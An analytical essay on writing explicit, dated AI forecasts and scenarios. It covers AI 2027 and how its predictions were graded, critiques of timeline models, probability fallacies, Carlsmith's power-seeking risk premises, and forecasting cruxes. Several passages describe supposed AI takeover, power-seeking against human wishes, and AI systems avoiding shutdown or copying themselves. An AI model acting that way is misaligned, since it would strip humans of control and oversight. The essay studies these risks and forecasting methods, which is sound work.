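Suppose an education minister estimates a 30% chance of expert-level AI by 2030. She can't tell from that number whether pupils will learn from AI tutors, whether employers will still ask for degrees, or which of her plans would fail first. To think about those questions, she has to imagine particular events in a particular order, and she will get many of them wrong.

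Explicit speculation means writing down concrete, dated guesses that people can check, and stating how uncertain each one is. The minister might write that by September 2029 most pupils over 14 will do their homework with an AI tutor (60%), and that by 2031 at least one large city will have cut its teaching staff by a tenth because of AI (15%). A prophet could make the same predictions but would claim to know they were true.

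Fiction can be just as concrete as a forecast. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark's *Import AI 458* (2026), an issue of his newsletter, contains a list of dated predictions followed by a short story about parents who put their dying daughter to sleep until AI finds a cure. Events can prove only the predictions wrong, because the story doesn't claim to describe what will happen.

A forecaster's best estimate of a date is usually the median, which takes into account all the dates they consider possible and how likely each one is. A detailed scenario follows a single path, which even its author may think unlikely.

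### The argument for writing it down

People who are unsure about AI might seem to have the least reason to write detailed stories about it. The argument that they should goes like this:

1. People act on expectations about AI whether or not they state them.
2. Once somebody states an expectation, other people can criticise it and later score it.
3. Writing out a sequence of events exposes gaps that a bare probability hides.
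4. If the writer says how confident she is, readers won't mistake her story for knowledge.
5. So people who are unsure about the future should speculate in detail and label their confidence.

A university that opens a four-year translation degree is acting as if its graduates will find work, even if nobody there has said so. Many large commitments make sense only in some futures, so people who make them are relying on a forecast, knowingly or not. Some decisions don't depend on a forecast in this way. For example, a family with six months' wages in the bank will be glad to have the money in almost any future.

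Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, told AXRP that people who keep their forecasts vague are right more often, but that working through the details produces specific hypotheses, which can be valuable even when each is unlikely. A scenario is also harder to score than a question in a forecasting tournament, because someone has to decide which of its sentences count as predictions.

The other two premises are claims about what happens when people write and read scenarios. Two well-known ones provide most of the evidence.

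### "What 2026 Looks Like"

In August 2021, more than a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT, Daniel Kokotajlo published *What 2026 looks like*, an imagined history of the next five years of AI. He wrote 2022 first, assumed that it had happened, wrote 2023 on that basis, and carried on. He worked forwards to avoid choosing an ending and then arranging events to reach it, as most storytellers do. He expected the real world to diverge quickly from his account.

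Several events in the story are close to what happened. Companies turn language models into chatbots that are fun but erratic, and by 2023 the hype is "insane". In 2025 companies lose interest in making models bigger and instead let them run for longer before they answer. In 2026 AI assistants finally do useful work.

*Evaluating "What 2026 Looks Like" So Far* (2025) checked 35 claims about 2022 to 2024. It rated 19 as completely right, 9 as partly right or ambiguous, and 7 as wrong. Accuracy fell for later years, from seven of nine claims completely right for 2022 to seven of sixteen for 2024. Claims about technology seemed more accurate than claims about society. The figures are rough because the grader spent about an hour on them, relied mostly on intuition, and counted statements as loose as "the hype is building".

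Some of the misses were only about timing. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* points out that the United States restricted chip exports to China in 2022, not in 2024 as the story predicted, and that AI matched people at the negotiation game Diplomacy in 2022, not 2025. Other errors were larger. The story has the chip shortage easing in 2024 as new factories open, but the factories were late and the shortage got worse. It also mentions the election of Kamala Harris, who lost in 2024, though nothing else in the story depends on her.

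The story's biggest error was about propaganda. In it, AI-driven persuasion and censorship have split the internet by 2026 into four territories, belonging to the Western left, the Western right, the Chinese Communist Party and Vladimir Putin. In *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, Collier (2026) went through the story with Kokotajlo, who said he had basically got this wrong. But he also thought AI propaganda might be as powerful as he had predicted without anyone having noticed. He didn't specify in the story how to measure its power, so he has no clear way to find out.

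As 2026 ends, the scenario's 2026 chapter seems right about assistants but too cautious about what AI can do. It describes hundreds of millions of people talking regularly to chatbots, while Kokotajlo puts the real number in the billions. It doesn't mention AI helping to prove a famous mathematical conjecture or speeding up research at an AI company, though people had reported both by November.

Writing the story did expose gaps. Kokotajlo told Collier that he didn't think to ask what chatbots would say about their own feelings, or how companies would train them to answer, until he was writing about 2026. This became a real problem for the companies. But he missed another gap. He had imagined that developers would train assistants on video games and that people would play alongside them. Companies instead trained their agents mainly on coding, mathematics and web research. He says a rough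 calculation would have shown him that processing a game's images is expensive and would bring in little extra revenue. The story made sense without that calculation, so nothing prompted him to do it.

Kokotajlo's published chapters also omitted the scenario's outcome. He later explained that his median estimate for AGI had been about 2029, and that AI takes over the world in his unfinished chapter for 2027. Many readers who thought such AI was at least 20 years away had found the published chapters reasonable. He thinks they accepted each step without noticing where the steps led.

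One accurate scenario is limited evidence of skill, partly because people are more likely to remember scenarios that came true. Kokotajlo says he was lucky to get so many of the exact years right. He challenged anyone who used his errors against him to produce a better scenario they had written in 2021. That would be a fair comparison, but few people had written scenarios then.

### AI 2027

Kokotajlo published his next scenario in April 2025, written with Lifland, Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean and the blogger Scott Alexander, who did much of the writing. They again worked forwards from the present, one period at a time. The summary that Manuel reposted on the Effective Altruism Forum lists their materials as trend extrapolations, war games, expert feedback, experience at OpenAI and earlier forecasting successes.

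In *AI 2027*, coding agents become good enough in 2027 to speed up AI research, and superintelligence follows within about a year. China steals the leading American model, and the two countries race. The story has two endings. In one, the race continues and AI kills everyone, and in the other, people slow down and keep control.

AI Futures Project graded its own forecasts in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) and estimated that measurable progress in 2025 had run at about 65% of the speed in the story. The best score on the software test SWE-Bench Verified was 74.5% in mid-2025, against a forecast of 85%. OpenAI reached a valuation of $500 billion in October instead of June, but its annualised revenue was about $20 billion, against a forecast of $18 billion. The story gives the leading company a three-to-nine-month lead, but the real lead was two months at most.

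The group uses this speed to adjust its dates. In the story, the change from automated coding to superintelligence starts about 21 months after publication and ends after about 33. At 65% of that speed, those become 32 and 51 months, or December 2027 and mid-2029. Allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff moves the period to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

The result depends on how they average. They averaged the predictions in each category and then combined the categories. Averaging the 15 individual predictions instead gives 75%, and their median is 84%, partly because seven of them are about computing power, which grew roughly as expected. The score for how much AI speeds up software research was especially low. In a reply on the blog Second Thoughts, one of the graders attributed this mostly to a change in their estimate of how large the speed-up was, not how fast it was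 growing. Some predictions were also easy. The authors concede that their description of how companies train a model to follow written rules was already true when they published it.

In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues raised the estimate to between 70% and 90%. They thought the story's section on early 2026, "Coding Automation", had been very accurate. They did not think the same of the section on mid-2026, "China Wakes Up", because they saw no sign that the Chinese government had merged the country's AI projects. In the story, AI also multiplies the speed of AI research by 1.9 at the end of 2026. After METR's assessment of Anthropic in November, the group's own estimate was 1.7. That is close for a forecast made 19 months earlier, although the two figures may not measure exactly the same thing.

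This record is good evidence that the authors understand near-term AI. It is weaker evidence for the later chapters, which describe bigger changes and which nobody can check yet. Kokotajlo told Collier that the 2021 story covered a few technical transitions, from text predictors to agents, while *AI 2027* covers many more and should be harder to get right.

### The model behind the date

The story *AI 2027* came with a statistical model, which the blogger titotal, a computational physicist, criticized in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025). The model predicts when AI will become a "superhuman coder" by extending METR's time horizons. It assigns about a 40% chance to a curve on which each doubling takes 10% less time than the last. On such a curve, the horizon becomes infinite after a fixed time, whatever its starting value. Here the first doubling takes 4.5 months, so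 the horizon becomes infinite after 4.5/0.1 = 45 months, before the end of 2029. One person reran the simulation with a starting horizon of 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes, which is 60 billion times shorter, and the median date for a superhuman coder was still 2035.

titotal also found that part of the model did nothing. The authors described fitting a curve to AI's scores on a set of research problems, but the simulation ignored the fit and used dates that the forecasters had chosen by judgement. A graph that the authors had shared as a rough picture of their forecast did not come from the model either, and Lifland agreed that it was unrepresentative.

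Titotal drew six curves, all defensible on the evidence available in early 2025, to show how little anyone could conclude from the data. One of Lifland's co-authors thought a superhuman coder would need to complete, with 80% success, tasks that take a person a month and a half, while Lifland thought it would need to complete tasks that take a person ten years.

| How the time horizon grows | Reaches 1.5 months | Reaches 10 years |
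|---|---|---|
| Each doubling 20% shorter than the last | mid-2026 | mid-2026 |
| One of *AI 2027*'s own curves | mid-2026 | end of 2026 |
| Steady doubling at the fast pace of 2024–25 | mid-2027 | mid-2029 |
| Doubling that speeds up gently | mid-2029 | mid-2031 |
| Steady doubling at the pace of 2019–25 | 2031 | 2035 |
| Growth that stops at 10 hours | never | never |

The two fastest curves have already failed. In November 2026 the best public models had a horizon of up to 27 hours at 50% success, far short of a month and a half at 80%. The slower steady curve also looks wrong so far, because it would have raised the 80% horizon from 15 minutes in early 2025 to only about an hour by May 2026, and METR had already measured 3.1 hours by then. Progress since then has stayed closest to the third curve, which titotal did not favor over the others.

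Lifland and Kokotajlo paid titotal $500 for finding mistakes but maintained that superhuman coders by 2027 were a serious possibility. At first they thought the criticisms would hardly move their medians, but they later edited their reply to say that the resulting changes might move them significantly. Lifland had updated the model shortly before titotal published, pushing its dates back about two years, and titotal thought most of the objections still applied. *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* calls titotal's work useful but says it sometimes demanded too close a match with past data.

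This episode supports the claim that stating expectations lets people improve them. titotal could find the errors only because the authors had published their code. But the code also made the forecast look more scientific than it was. In December 2025 the authors added a disclaimer that it relied substantially on intuitive judgement. They had little choice but to rely on judgement, since a dozen data points cannot determine a curve with six or more parameters. Anyone who says that superhuman coders are decades away is relying on judgement too. A better criticism is that readers needed the disclaimer in April.

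### Jack Clark's lecture

Clark said in a lecture at Oxford on 20 May 2026 that AI's progress leaves everyone with a choice between exploring the future and retreating from the present. Explorers accept that AI will keep improving and ask what they want to do with it. People who retreat ignore or dismiss it and so have to react late, as he thinks many societies did to COVID.

Clark gave examples of exploring from his own work. He had an AI system read his newsletter's archive and then hundreds of research papers to produce graphs of AI progress, which would have taken him weeks. Anthropic now hires young people who grew up with language models and very experienced people who can think of ambitious projects. Clark said that much of the rest of the world, by contrast, was in denial about what AI can already do.

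The choice leaves out people who have thought hard about the future and expect change to be slow. Narayanan and Kapoor's account of why new technology takes decades to spread is as much an attempt to explore the future as Clark's. But Clark's challenge to sceptics, to explain how the world stays normal, is useful. A sceptic who answered with dates and probabilities would be doing what he recommends, even if she concluded he was wrong.

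Clark also gave dates of his own:

- **November 2026:** AI is good enough at biology to matter greatly for science and, potentially, for the spread of biological weapons.
- **April 2027:** A team of people and an AI system makes a discovery that will later win a Nobel Prize.
- **November 2027:** Companies that run autonomously bring in tens of millions of dollars.
- **April 2028:** Two-legged robots start doing useful work alongside tradespeople.
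- **December 2028:** AI systems can design their own successors autonomously.

November 2026 has passed, and Clark's prediction about weapons looks correct, but it had largely come true before he made it. According to the AI Futures Project, OpenAI had already raised its rating of its models' biological risk to "High", and Anthropic had adopted stricter safeguards for the same reason. The half of the prediction about science has no threshold, so almost any useful result would satisfy it. Clark also predicted that by November AI would be running parts of his life without supervision, which only he can confirm.

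The later predictions are bolder, but some are hard to score. Nobel committees often wait decades, so it may be a long time before anyone can judge the discovery predicted for April 2027. Clark's list is concrete and dated, but it gives no probabilities, which are the part of explicit speculation that expresses humility. If robots aren't helping plumbers by April 2028, we won't know whether he was 55% sure, which would make the error small, or 95% sure, which would make it serious.

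### Why a detailed story feels likely

If a story has ten independent steps, each with an 80% chance of happening, the chance that all ten happen is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. If the steps share a cause, such as unexpectedly fast progress in AI, the chance of the whole story can be higher, but it can't exceed the chance of its least likely step.

Such a story can still be mostly right, since there is a 68% chance that at least eight of the ten independent steps happen. People should therefore score a scenario's claims separately, and "it didn't happen exactly like that" is a weak criticism.

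Readers tend to mistakenly find a story more believable as its author adds detail. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman demonstrated this in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983). In July 1982 they asked two groups, totaling 115 professional analysts at a forecasting conference, to estimate the chance of events in 1983. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations. The other estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two powers would then suspend relations. The average estimates were 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for both events.

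In a study by Tversky and Kahneman, professional analysts rated a Soviet invasion of Poland together with a suspension of US-Soviet diplomatic relations as more probable than other analysts rated a suspension alone. The two events together cannot be more probable, because every future with both also includes a suspension. Tversky and Kahneman called this error the conjunction fallacy. Adding the invasion made the forecast less probable, but it gave a reason for the suspension, and the analysts seem to have judged how well the events fitted together.

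In their most famous test, they described Linda, a 31-year-old woman who is single, outspoken and bright, and who cared deeply about discrimination as a student. Of 142 students, 85% thought she was more likely to be a bank teller and a feminist than a bank teller. Some may have taken "bank teller" to mean one who isn't a feminist, in which case their answer made sense. That reading can't explain the result about Poland, because neither group of analysts saw the other group's question.

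Detail could easily mislead forecasts about AI in the same way. "The United States slows down AI development before 2030" sounds rather unlikely. "In 2028 an AI system shuts down hospitals in six states, and the United States slows down AI development" may sound more plausible, though it requires more to happen and allows less time for it. The hospital details are useful to an official who wants to plan for such an attack, but they should not raise her estimate of a slowdown unless she had never considered that kind of cause.

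Counting cases makes people less likely to rate a detailed claim as more probable than the broader claim that contains it. Tversky and Kahneman asked people to estimate the percentage of men in a survey who had had a heart attack, and the percentage who were both over 55 and had had one. About 65% gave the second group a higher figure, even though everyone in it also belongs to the first. When they asked other people how many of 100 men belonged to each group, only 25% made the mistake. A reader of *AI 2027* could similarly imagine 100 ways the next three years might go, count those in which China steals the leading model, and then count how many of those thefts happen in 2027.

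### How a date loses its label

Kokotajlo's median for the main event in *AI 2027* moved from 2027 to 2028 while the authors were writing it, and the other authors had later medians. They kept 2027 in the title because it was still Kokotajlo's most likely year and, according to Astral Codex Ten, because it would have been annoying to change. Many readers took it for the authors' central forecast. Alexander suggested reading the story as roughly an 80th-percentile fast scenario, meaning the authors saw only about a one in five chance of events moving at least that quickly.

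The authors did explain this, but in a footnote and in posts that reached far fewer people than the website, which almost a million people visited within weeks. When newspapers later mistook the story's year for a median, the AI Futures Project conceded that it had not displayed its old medians prominently.

So a confidence label protects readers only if people repeat it along with the story. People repeat a title because it is short, but they leave out the footnotes. Kokotajlo's 2021 story had a stronger label, a page of warnings at the start about how little he knew, but far fewer people read it.

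### Forecasts that change the outcome

Some forecasts help cause what they predict. The sociologist Robert Merton, who named the self-fulfilling prophecy in 1948, gave the example of a sound bank that fails because customers hear it is about to fail and withdraw their money. A story in which China steals American AI and races ahead could have a similar effect if officials in both countries read it and decide to race first. Clark ended his lecture by saying that the new world will come only if people choose to believe in it and build it.

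Other forecasts turn out wrong because people act on them. Before 2000, programmers spent years repairing software that stored the year as two digits. Little went wrong on 1 January, and people still argue about how much would have gone wrong without the repairs.

This makes it hard to know what number to publish. Suppose a catastrophe has a 30% chance if a government does nothing and a 5% chance if it passes a safety law, and that the law's chance of passing is twice the published forecast. If a forecaster publishes 30%, the law has a 60% chance, so the true risk becomes 0.4 × 30% + 0.6 × 5%, or 15%. If she publishes 10%, the law has only a 20% chance and the true risk is 25%. Only a forecast of 20% is still correct after she publishes it, because the law then has a 40% chance and the true risk is 20%.

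She would do better to publish both conditional forecasts, 30% without the law and 5% with it, which stay correct whatever the government decides. In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues did part of this by stating that their dates assume AI develops as fast as technically feasible.

The drawback is that only one of the two forecasts can be scored. If the law passes and no catastrophe follows, nobody will learn whether 30% was right. This also gives forecasters an excuse. *Consider chilling out in 2028* points out that if *AI 2027* doesn't come true, people could say this is because it went viral and changed what everybody did, so they should keep sounding the alarm. The post asks what we should expect to see if that were true, rather than the forecast simply being wrong.

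Forecasters can answer that question in advance by listing what would count as prevention. For *AI 2027*, the list might include a treaty that limits computing power or a law that delays the release of new models by six months. If something on the list happens, they don't score their forecast for an unrestricted race. If neither the listed events nor the predicted ones happen, the forecasters were wrong.

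### Several stories, stated odds and a date for review

Someone who writes only one scenario invites readers to treat it as the forecast. The two endings of *AI 2027* only partly avoid this, because they share the same events and timing until they diverge. A better set of scenarios would diverge earlier. The education minister could write one story in which AI tutors replace much classroom teaching by 2030, one in which schools buy them and pupils barely use them, and one in which a scandal leads parents to reject them. She might give these probabilities of 20%, 35% and 10%, leaving 35% for futures she hasn't described. If she left out the probabilities, readers would probably take the middle story as her prediction. The remaining 35% shows them that the three stories don't cover every possibility.

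She should put the odds next to the claims, including in the title if it contains a date. She should also mark the details included only to make the story readable, such as the name of a future president, so that nobody gives her credit or blame for them. For each story, she should pick an early event that would make it more or less likely than the others. For example, if fewer than a tenth of pupils have used the tutors by the end of the first year, she should take away most of the first story's 20% probability.

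Finally, she should choose a review date and decide beforehand which statements count and who will grade them. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) did this for ten predictions about what AI would be able to do by the end of the year, and reviewed them on 13 August. One prediction gave an 80% chance that AI would still be unable to play Pokémon, or a similarly difficult video game, as well as a typical ten-year-old. A Claude model finished one Pokémon game in May after months of play, and a newer model finished another in June in about 50 hours. The author marked the prediction as apparently false, which gives it a Brier score of 0.64.

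## Breaking a large forecast into parts

An AI system either finishes a video game or it doesn't, so a prediction about one is easy to grade. "How soon will AI transform office work?" has no such test. A forecaster can turn it into something that people can check and argue about in five steps:

1. Define the outcome clearly enough for a stranger to tell whether it has happened. "Transform office work" might become "do half of all knowledge work".
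2. Split the way there into stages. AI has to become able to do the work, and then employers have to put it to use.
3. Give a range for each stage, with probabilities.
4. State what each stage depends on, including the other stages.
5. Name the evidence that would change each range, before it arrives.

People with different knowledge can then help with different stages. An economist who has studied how firms adopt software can estimate how long employers will take to adopt a new technology without a view on neural networks.

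### Why the definition comes first

Forecasts of advanced AI depend heavily on how the milestone is defined. In the 2023 survey by Katja Grace and colleagues, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for full automation of labour. A year earlier, according to Sarma and colleagues, the medians were 2060 and 2164. The dates moved 13 and 48 years earlier over a year that included the release of ChatGPT, but both shifts were smaller than the 69-year gap between the two milestones in the 2023 survey.

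The two answers are also hard to reconcile. Every job consists of tasks, so machines that outperform people at every task could do every job. Some respondents may have taken the labour question to be about when employers would actually replace everyone, which is how Sarma and colleagues interpret it.

In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel gave 2050 as its date for AGI. The panel was using a different definition and assuming that AGI arrives before 2100, so the later date doesn't show that experts have become more cautious.

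Better wording only partly resolves the ambiguity in a forecasting question. In *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress*, the forecaster Nuño Sempere mentions a colleague who knows of at least five definitions of human-level AGI. The share of work that AI has automated is just as hard to define, because new technology often replaces a job with something different. Portable music players, for example, gave people another way to hear music without automating concerts. Sempere suggests asking several overlapping questions and combining the answers, though this costs more and can be dull for the forecasters.

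### Alexander's forecast, stage by stage

Scott Alexander published a forecast with most of these parts in *My AI Opinions* (2026). He defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and the diffusion gap as the time from AGI until AI actually does half of them.

| | AGI arrives | Diffusion gap |
|---|---|---|
| 25% chance | by 2027 | under 3 years |
| 50% chance | by 2034 | under 10 years |
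| 75% chance | by 2045 | no figure |
| What would speed it up | AI that improves itself | AI that sets itself up in companies and trains their staff |
| What would slow it down | a shortage of computing power from about 2028 | regulation |

He gives no 75% figure for the gap because he expects other changes to have made the idea obsolete by then. His dates also assume no nuclear war and no international pause on AI research. They would be later without the assumption of no pause, since he sees a 40% chance that the United States and China will agree to a well-designed one before people lose the ability to stop AI.

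AI will do half of knowledge work by 2030 only if both stages go quickly. If the stages are independent, the chance of this is 25% × 25%, or about 6%. Adding three years to 2027 and keeping the 25% would overstate the chance.

The arrival date and the length of the gap probably aren't independent. If AGI arrives by 2027, one likely reason is that AI has been speeding up its own development, and AI that good might also fit itself into companies quickly. Suppose the chance of a gap under three years is 60% after an early arrival. The probability of both an early arrival and a short gap is then 25% × 60%, or 15%. The forecaster also has to lower the chance of a short gap after a later arrival to about 13%, because Alexander's overall figure for a short gap is still 25%.

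The dependence could also run the other way, because an early arrival would give regulators less time to prepare, and they might react by blocking AI from many jobs. Depending on how the stages are linked, the path could have any probability from zero to 25%, so two forecasters who agree on the probability of each stage can still disagree widely about how likely the whole path is.

Stages can also overlap. Alexander's median for the time from AGI to AI smarter than human geniuses in most fields is four years, while his median for the diffusion gap is ten. He therefore expects that superhuman AI will probably arrive before ordinary AGI has finished spreading, and it might then speed up the rest of that spread.

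An early arrival followed by a short gap is also only one way to reach the outcome. To find the chance that AI does half of knowledge work by the end of 2037, a forecaster has to add up every combination that gets there in time. This table does so with Alexander's figures, treating the stages as independent and spreading the probability evenly within each period:

| AGI arrives | Chance | Chance that the gap is short enough | Both |
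|---|---|---|---|
| By the end of 2027 | 25% | 50% | 12.5% |
| 2028–2034 | 25% | 37.5% | 9.4% |
| 2035–2037 | 7% | 12.5% | 0.9% |
| Later, or never | 43% | 0% | 0% |

The total is about 23%. Counting only the cases where AGI arrives by 2027 would have given little more than half of that, and would have left out Alexander's most likely scenario, in which AGI arrives in 2031 and AI does more than half of jobs by the late 2030s. Even the full table leaves out the effect of AI that falls short of AGI. AI that could do only 70% of knowledge-work jobs wouldn't count as AGI, but employers might still use it for half of them.

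### The multiple-stage fallacy

Splitting a forecast can also make an outcome look much less likely than it is. In August 2015, the statistician Nate Silver put Donald Trump's chance of winning the Republican nomination for president at about 2%, and Trump went on to win it. Silver had listed six stages that Trump would have to get through, given him a 50% chance at each one, and multiplied the six chances together.

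One upset doesn't prove that 2% was wrong. But once Trump had got through four of the stages, Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, while prediction markets gave 74%. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI, used this case in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy* (2016) to describe three mistakes:

- People estimate a later stage as things look today, when they should imagine that the earlier stages have already happened.
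- They forget that there may be a way around some of the stages.
- They avoid very high probabilities, so each extra stage drags the total down.

Estimating each stage without assuming that the earlier ones succeeded can make a forecast very inaccurate. Suppose a candidate is equally likely to be strong or weak, and nobody knows which. A strong candidate passes each stage 90% of the time and a weak one 10% of the time, so at the start each stage appears to have a 50% chance of success. Multiplying six of these chances gives 1.6%. But a strong candidate passes all six stages 53% of the time and a weak one almost never does, so the true chance is almost 27%. A forecaster who accounted for the earlier successes would estimate 50% for the first stage, 82% for the second and about 90% for each one after that.

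Yudkowsky's worst example was Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the odds that cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them) will work. Kaufman replied that his probabilities already accounted for the earlier stages and that he knew of only one likely path to success. He also wanted to see more cases before anyone called the method a fallacy. He has a point, since some plans do need many things to go right.

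It is still hard to imagine what success at one step would imply for later ones. One commenter noted that Kaufman's figures implied only about a 3% chance that the freezing and storage would go well. If they did go well, that might be because cryonics had become a big, successful industry, which would also make it more likely that someone would invent a way to revive people.

### Carlsmith's estimate of AI catastrophe

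The best-known dispute about this method in AI concerns Joe Carlsmith's report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), first released in 2021. Carlsmith estimated a 5% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2070 by multiplying the probabilities of six premises, each conditional on the earlier ones being true. Nate Soares gave his own quick estimates in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (2021).

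| Premise | Carlsmith | Soares |
|---|---|---|
| People can build AI that beats the best humans at tasks that bring power, makes plans and understands how power would help it | 65% | 85% |
| They have strong incentives to build it | 80% | 100% |
| Versions that won't seek power against people's wishes are much harder to build than versions that will but look attractive to use | 40% | 90% |
| Some systems in use do seek power in this way and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 95% |
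| This grows until almost all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 95% |
| That drastically reduces the value of humanity's future | 95% | 100% |
| **All six** | **5%** | **69%** |

Soares argued that Carlsmith's number came largely from his method of multiplying the probabilities of separate steps. Someone who tries to sound reasonably uncertain by giving each step about 50% will end up near 1.6% with six steps and near 12.5% with three. Soares noticed the effect in his own figures, which gave 77% when he used only three steps.

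Carlsmith had anticipated much of this criticism, warning that people find it hard to imagine the earlier premises coming true, that adding premises tends to lower the result, and that a catastrophe could happen even if some premises were false. He also wrote a version with three premises, which still came to about 5%. This match is weak evidence against Soares's criticism, because Carlsmith chose the shorter version's figures to be consistent with the longer one's.

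Soares's best argument is that whichever outcome is broken into a list of requirements will look unlikely. He imagined someone who thinks that humanity will survive only if it has at least 20 years to prepare (50%), the technical problem is fairly easy (75%) and researchers take it seriously and are competent (60%). Multiplying these gives a 22.5% chance of survival. In *Eli's review of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Eli Lifland similarly complained that Carlsmith had asked how people might fail to avoid a catastrophe rather than how they would reach a situation where one was very unlikely.

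Carlsmith answered that people might survive without meeting all three of Soares's conditions. That is true, but a catastrophe could also happen without all six of Carlsmith's premises. Each list therefore gives only a minimum probability for the outcome it describes. If we accepted both sets of numbers, we would know only that the risk is between 5% and 77.5%.

Carlsmith also said that long lists are not always misleading, since some outcomes, such as winning the lottery and then being struck by lightning during a shark attack, do require several unlikely events. He advised finding whatever might make several premises true together and making it a separate premise. For the Trump forecast, that would have meant first asking how good a campaigner he was.

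Carlsmith's 5% estimate was not very precise. When he tried low and high values for each premise, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%. His central estimate also moved between 1% and 10%, depending partly on his mood, and by May 2022 he had raised it to over 10%.

The premises are more useful for finding where two people disagree. Soares's total is about 13 times Carlsmith's, and two questions account for a factor of more than five. One is how hard it is to build AI that won't seek power, and the other is whether people would contain AI that had already done great damage. On containment, Soares pointed out that even COVID hadn't led governments to ban risky virus research. Carlsmith replied that much smaller disasters at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl had turned people against nuclear power. They could argue about these examples without settling on a figure for extinction.

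People don't judge such premises separately, though. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts and found two clusters of beliefs. Experts who expected future AI to be a tool without goals of its own also tended to think people could always switch it off and that others exaggerate the risk. Those who expected AI to develop a drive for self-preservation were more likely to want researchers to worry about catastrophe. Only about a tenth of the people Field contacted replied, so the clusters may differ in size among experts generally. But the pattern suggests someone who changes her mind about one premise should recheck the others.

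A list of alternatives can mislead in the other direction, as *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* points out. Suppose a project can fail in ten mutually exclusive ways, each with a 2% chance. If a forecaster feels that 2% is too low and writes 5% for each, her total rises from 20% to 50%.

### Conditional forecasts

Each of Carlsmith's premises after the first is a conditional forecast, the probability of one event given others. Such forecasts can help governments choose a policy, but they don't necessarily show what the policy would achieve.

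Alexander's views on a pause illustrate the problem. Before he considered a pause realistic, he put the risk that AI would wipe out humanity at 20%. He now gives a pause a 40% chance. If a pause would remove the danger, and were equally likely no matter how hard AI is to control, his estimate should fall to 12% (60% of 20%). He leaves it at about 20% because he expects a pause mainly to delay the danger. He also thinks a pause is more likely in worlds that would have gone well anyway, because progress is slower there and people get more warnings. He admits he may also have grown attached to the number.

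Invented figures show how misleading this can be. Suppose AI is equally likely to be hard or easy to control:

| | Chance of a pause | Risk, with or without a pause |
|---|---|---|
| Hard to control | 20% | 30% |
| Easy to control | 60% | 10% |

In this example, a pause has no effect on the risk. But the risk is 15% given a pause and 23% without one, because most pauses happen where AI is easy to control. A minister who asked forecasters for only those two numbers would think that a pause prevented a third of the risk. She should also ask for both numbers assuming that AI is hard to control, and again assuming that it is easy.

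### How to find a crux

Conditional forecasts can also help people who disagree find a crux, a question whose answer would change at least one side's view. The best cruxes resolve soon and would move both sides. Suppose a sceptic and a worrier disagree about the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2100, and somebody suggests asking whether independent testers will catch an AI system trying to avoid being shut down by 2030:

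| | Chance of yes | Risk if yes | Risk if no | Risk now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptic | 10% | 5.5% | 0.5% | 1% |
| Worrier | 80% | 22% | 12% | 20% |

The sceptic and the worrier are now 19 percentage points apart. A yes would narrow the gap to 16.5 points, mostly because it would surprise the sceptic, and a no would narrow it to 11.5 points because it would surprise the worrier. If they both expected the same answer, or if neither would change their mind much, the question would be a poor crux, however interesting it was.

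*Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk (FRI)* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes a project in which 22 people looked for real cruxes of this kind in April and May 2023. The Forecasting Research Institute ran it as an adversarial collaboration, a joint study by people who disagree. Eleven participants were sceptics, nine of them superforecasters. The other eleven were experts worried about AI, whom the researchers found through the effective altruism movement and Open Philanthropy, which funded the project.

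Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried expert spent 31. The sceptics' median estimate of the probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%. Many participants said that something other than the project's arguments had changed their estimates.

One of the best cruxes was whether METR or a similar group would find by 2030 that AI had dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The sceptics distrusted long theoretical arguments but would take a demonstration seriously, and the worried group would become somewhat less worried if years passed without one. The researchers expected the answer to narrow the gap between the groups by only about 5%, or 1.2 of 22.7 percentage points. They noted that if one question could settle most of the dispute,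 the two sides would probably already disagree less.

The groups also wanted different evidence. The worried experts' best questions were mostly about research on keeping AI under control, while the sceptics' were about lethal technologies and AI systems that seek power. AI's effects on the economy in the next few years weren't a strong crux for either group.

The sceptics and the worried group disagreed less about the distant future. Both thought AI would very probably outperform people at almost all economically relevant thinking by 2100. The sceptics gave a 30% chance that AI would do severe harm to humanity within a thousand years, and the worried group gave 40%. But the sceptics' median date for AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2450, while the worried group's was 2045.

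Rosenberg and colleagues found that each group could summarise the other's arguments well. One reader was less sure, because the sceptics' summary of the worried group's position left out that group's opening point, that many things have to go right for humanity to survive. Soares had made the same point against Carlsmith.

It may be possible to find more informative questions. For *Conditional Trees*, another Forecasting Research Institute project, researchers interviewed 21 AI experts and three superforecasters and wrote 75 questions. Eight superforecasters then estimated how each answer would change their view of the risk of extinction. On average, the questions that resolve in 2030 were nine times more informative than the most popular AI questions on two forecasting sites. This result is encouraging, but it relies on only eight people's predictions of how their own views would change.

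### Three cruxes about AI timelines

Many disputes about dates come down to a few questions. Sarma and colleagues name three:

| Crux | The disagreement | Evidence that would help |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Whether larger versions of today's AI can reach AGI, or people need a new approach | How well the most expensive models handle problems unlike any in their training |
| Diffusion | How fast AGI would change the economy | Hard to get in advance, because current adoption figures fit both views |
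| Takeoff | How fast AI would improve after matching people at key tasks | How much AI research AI does, and whether the research speeds up |

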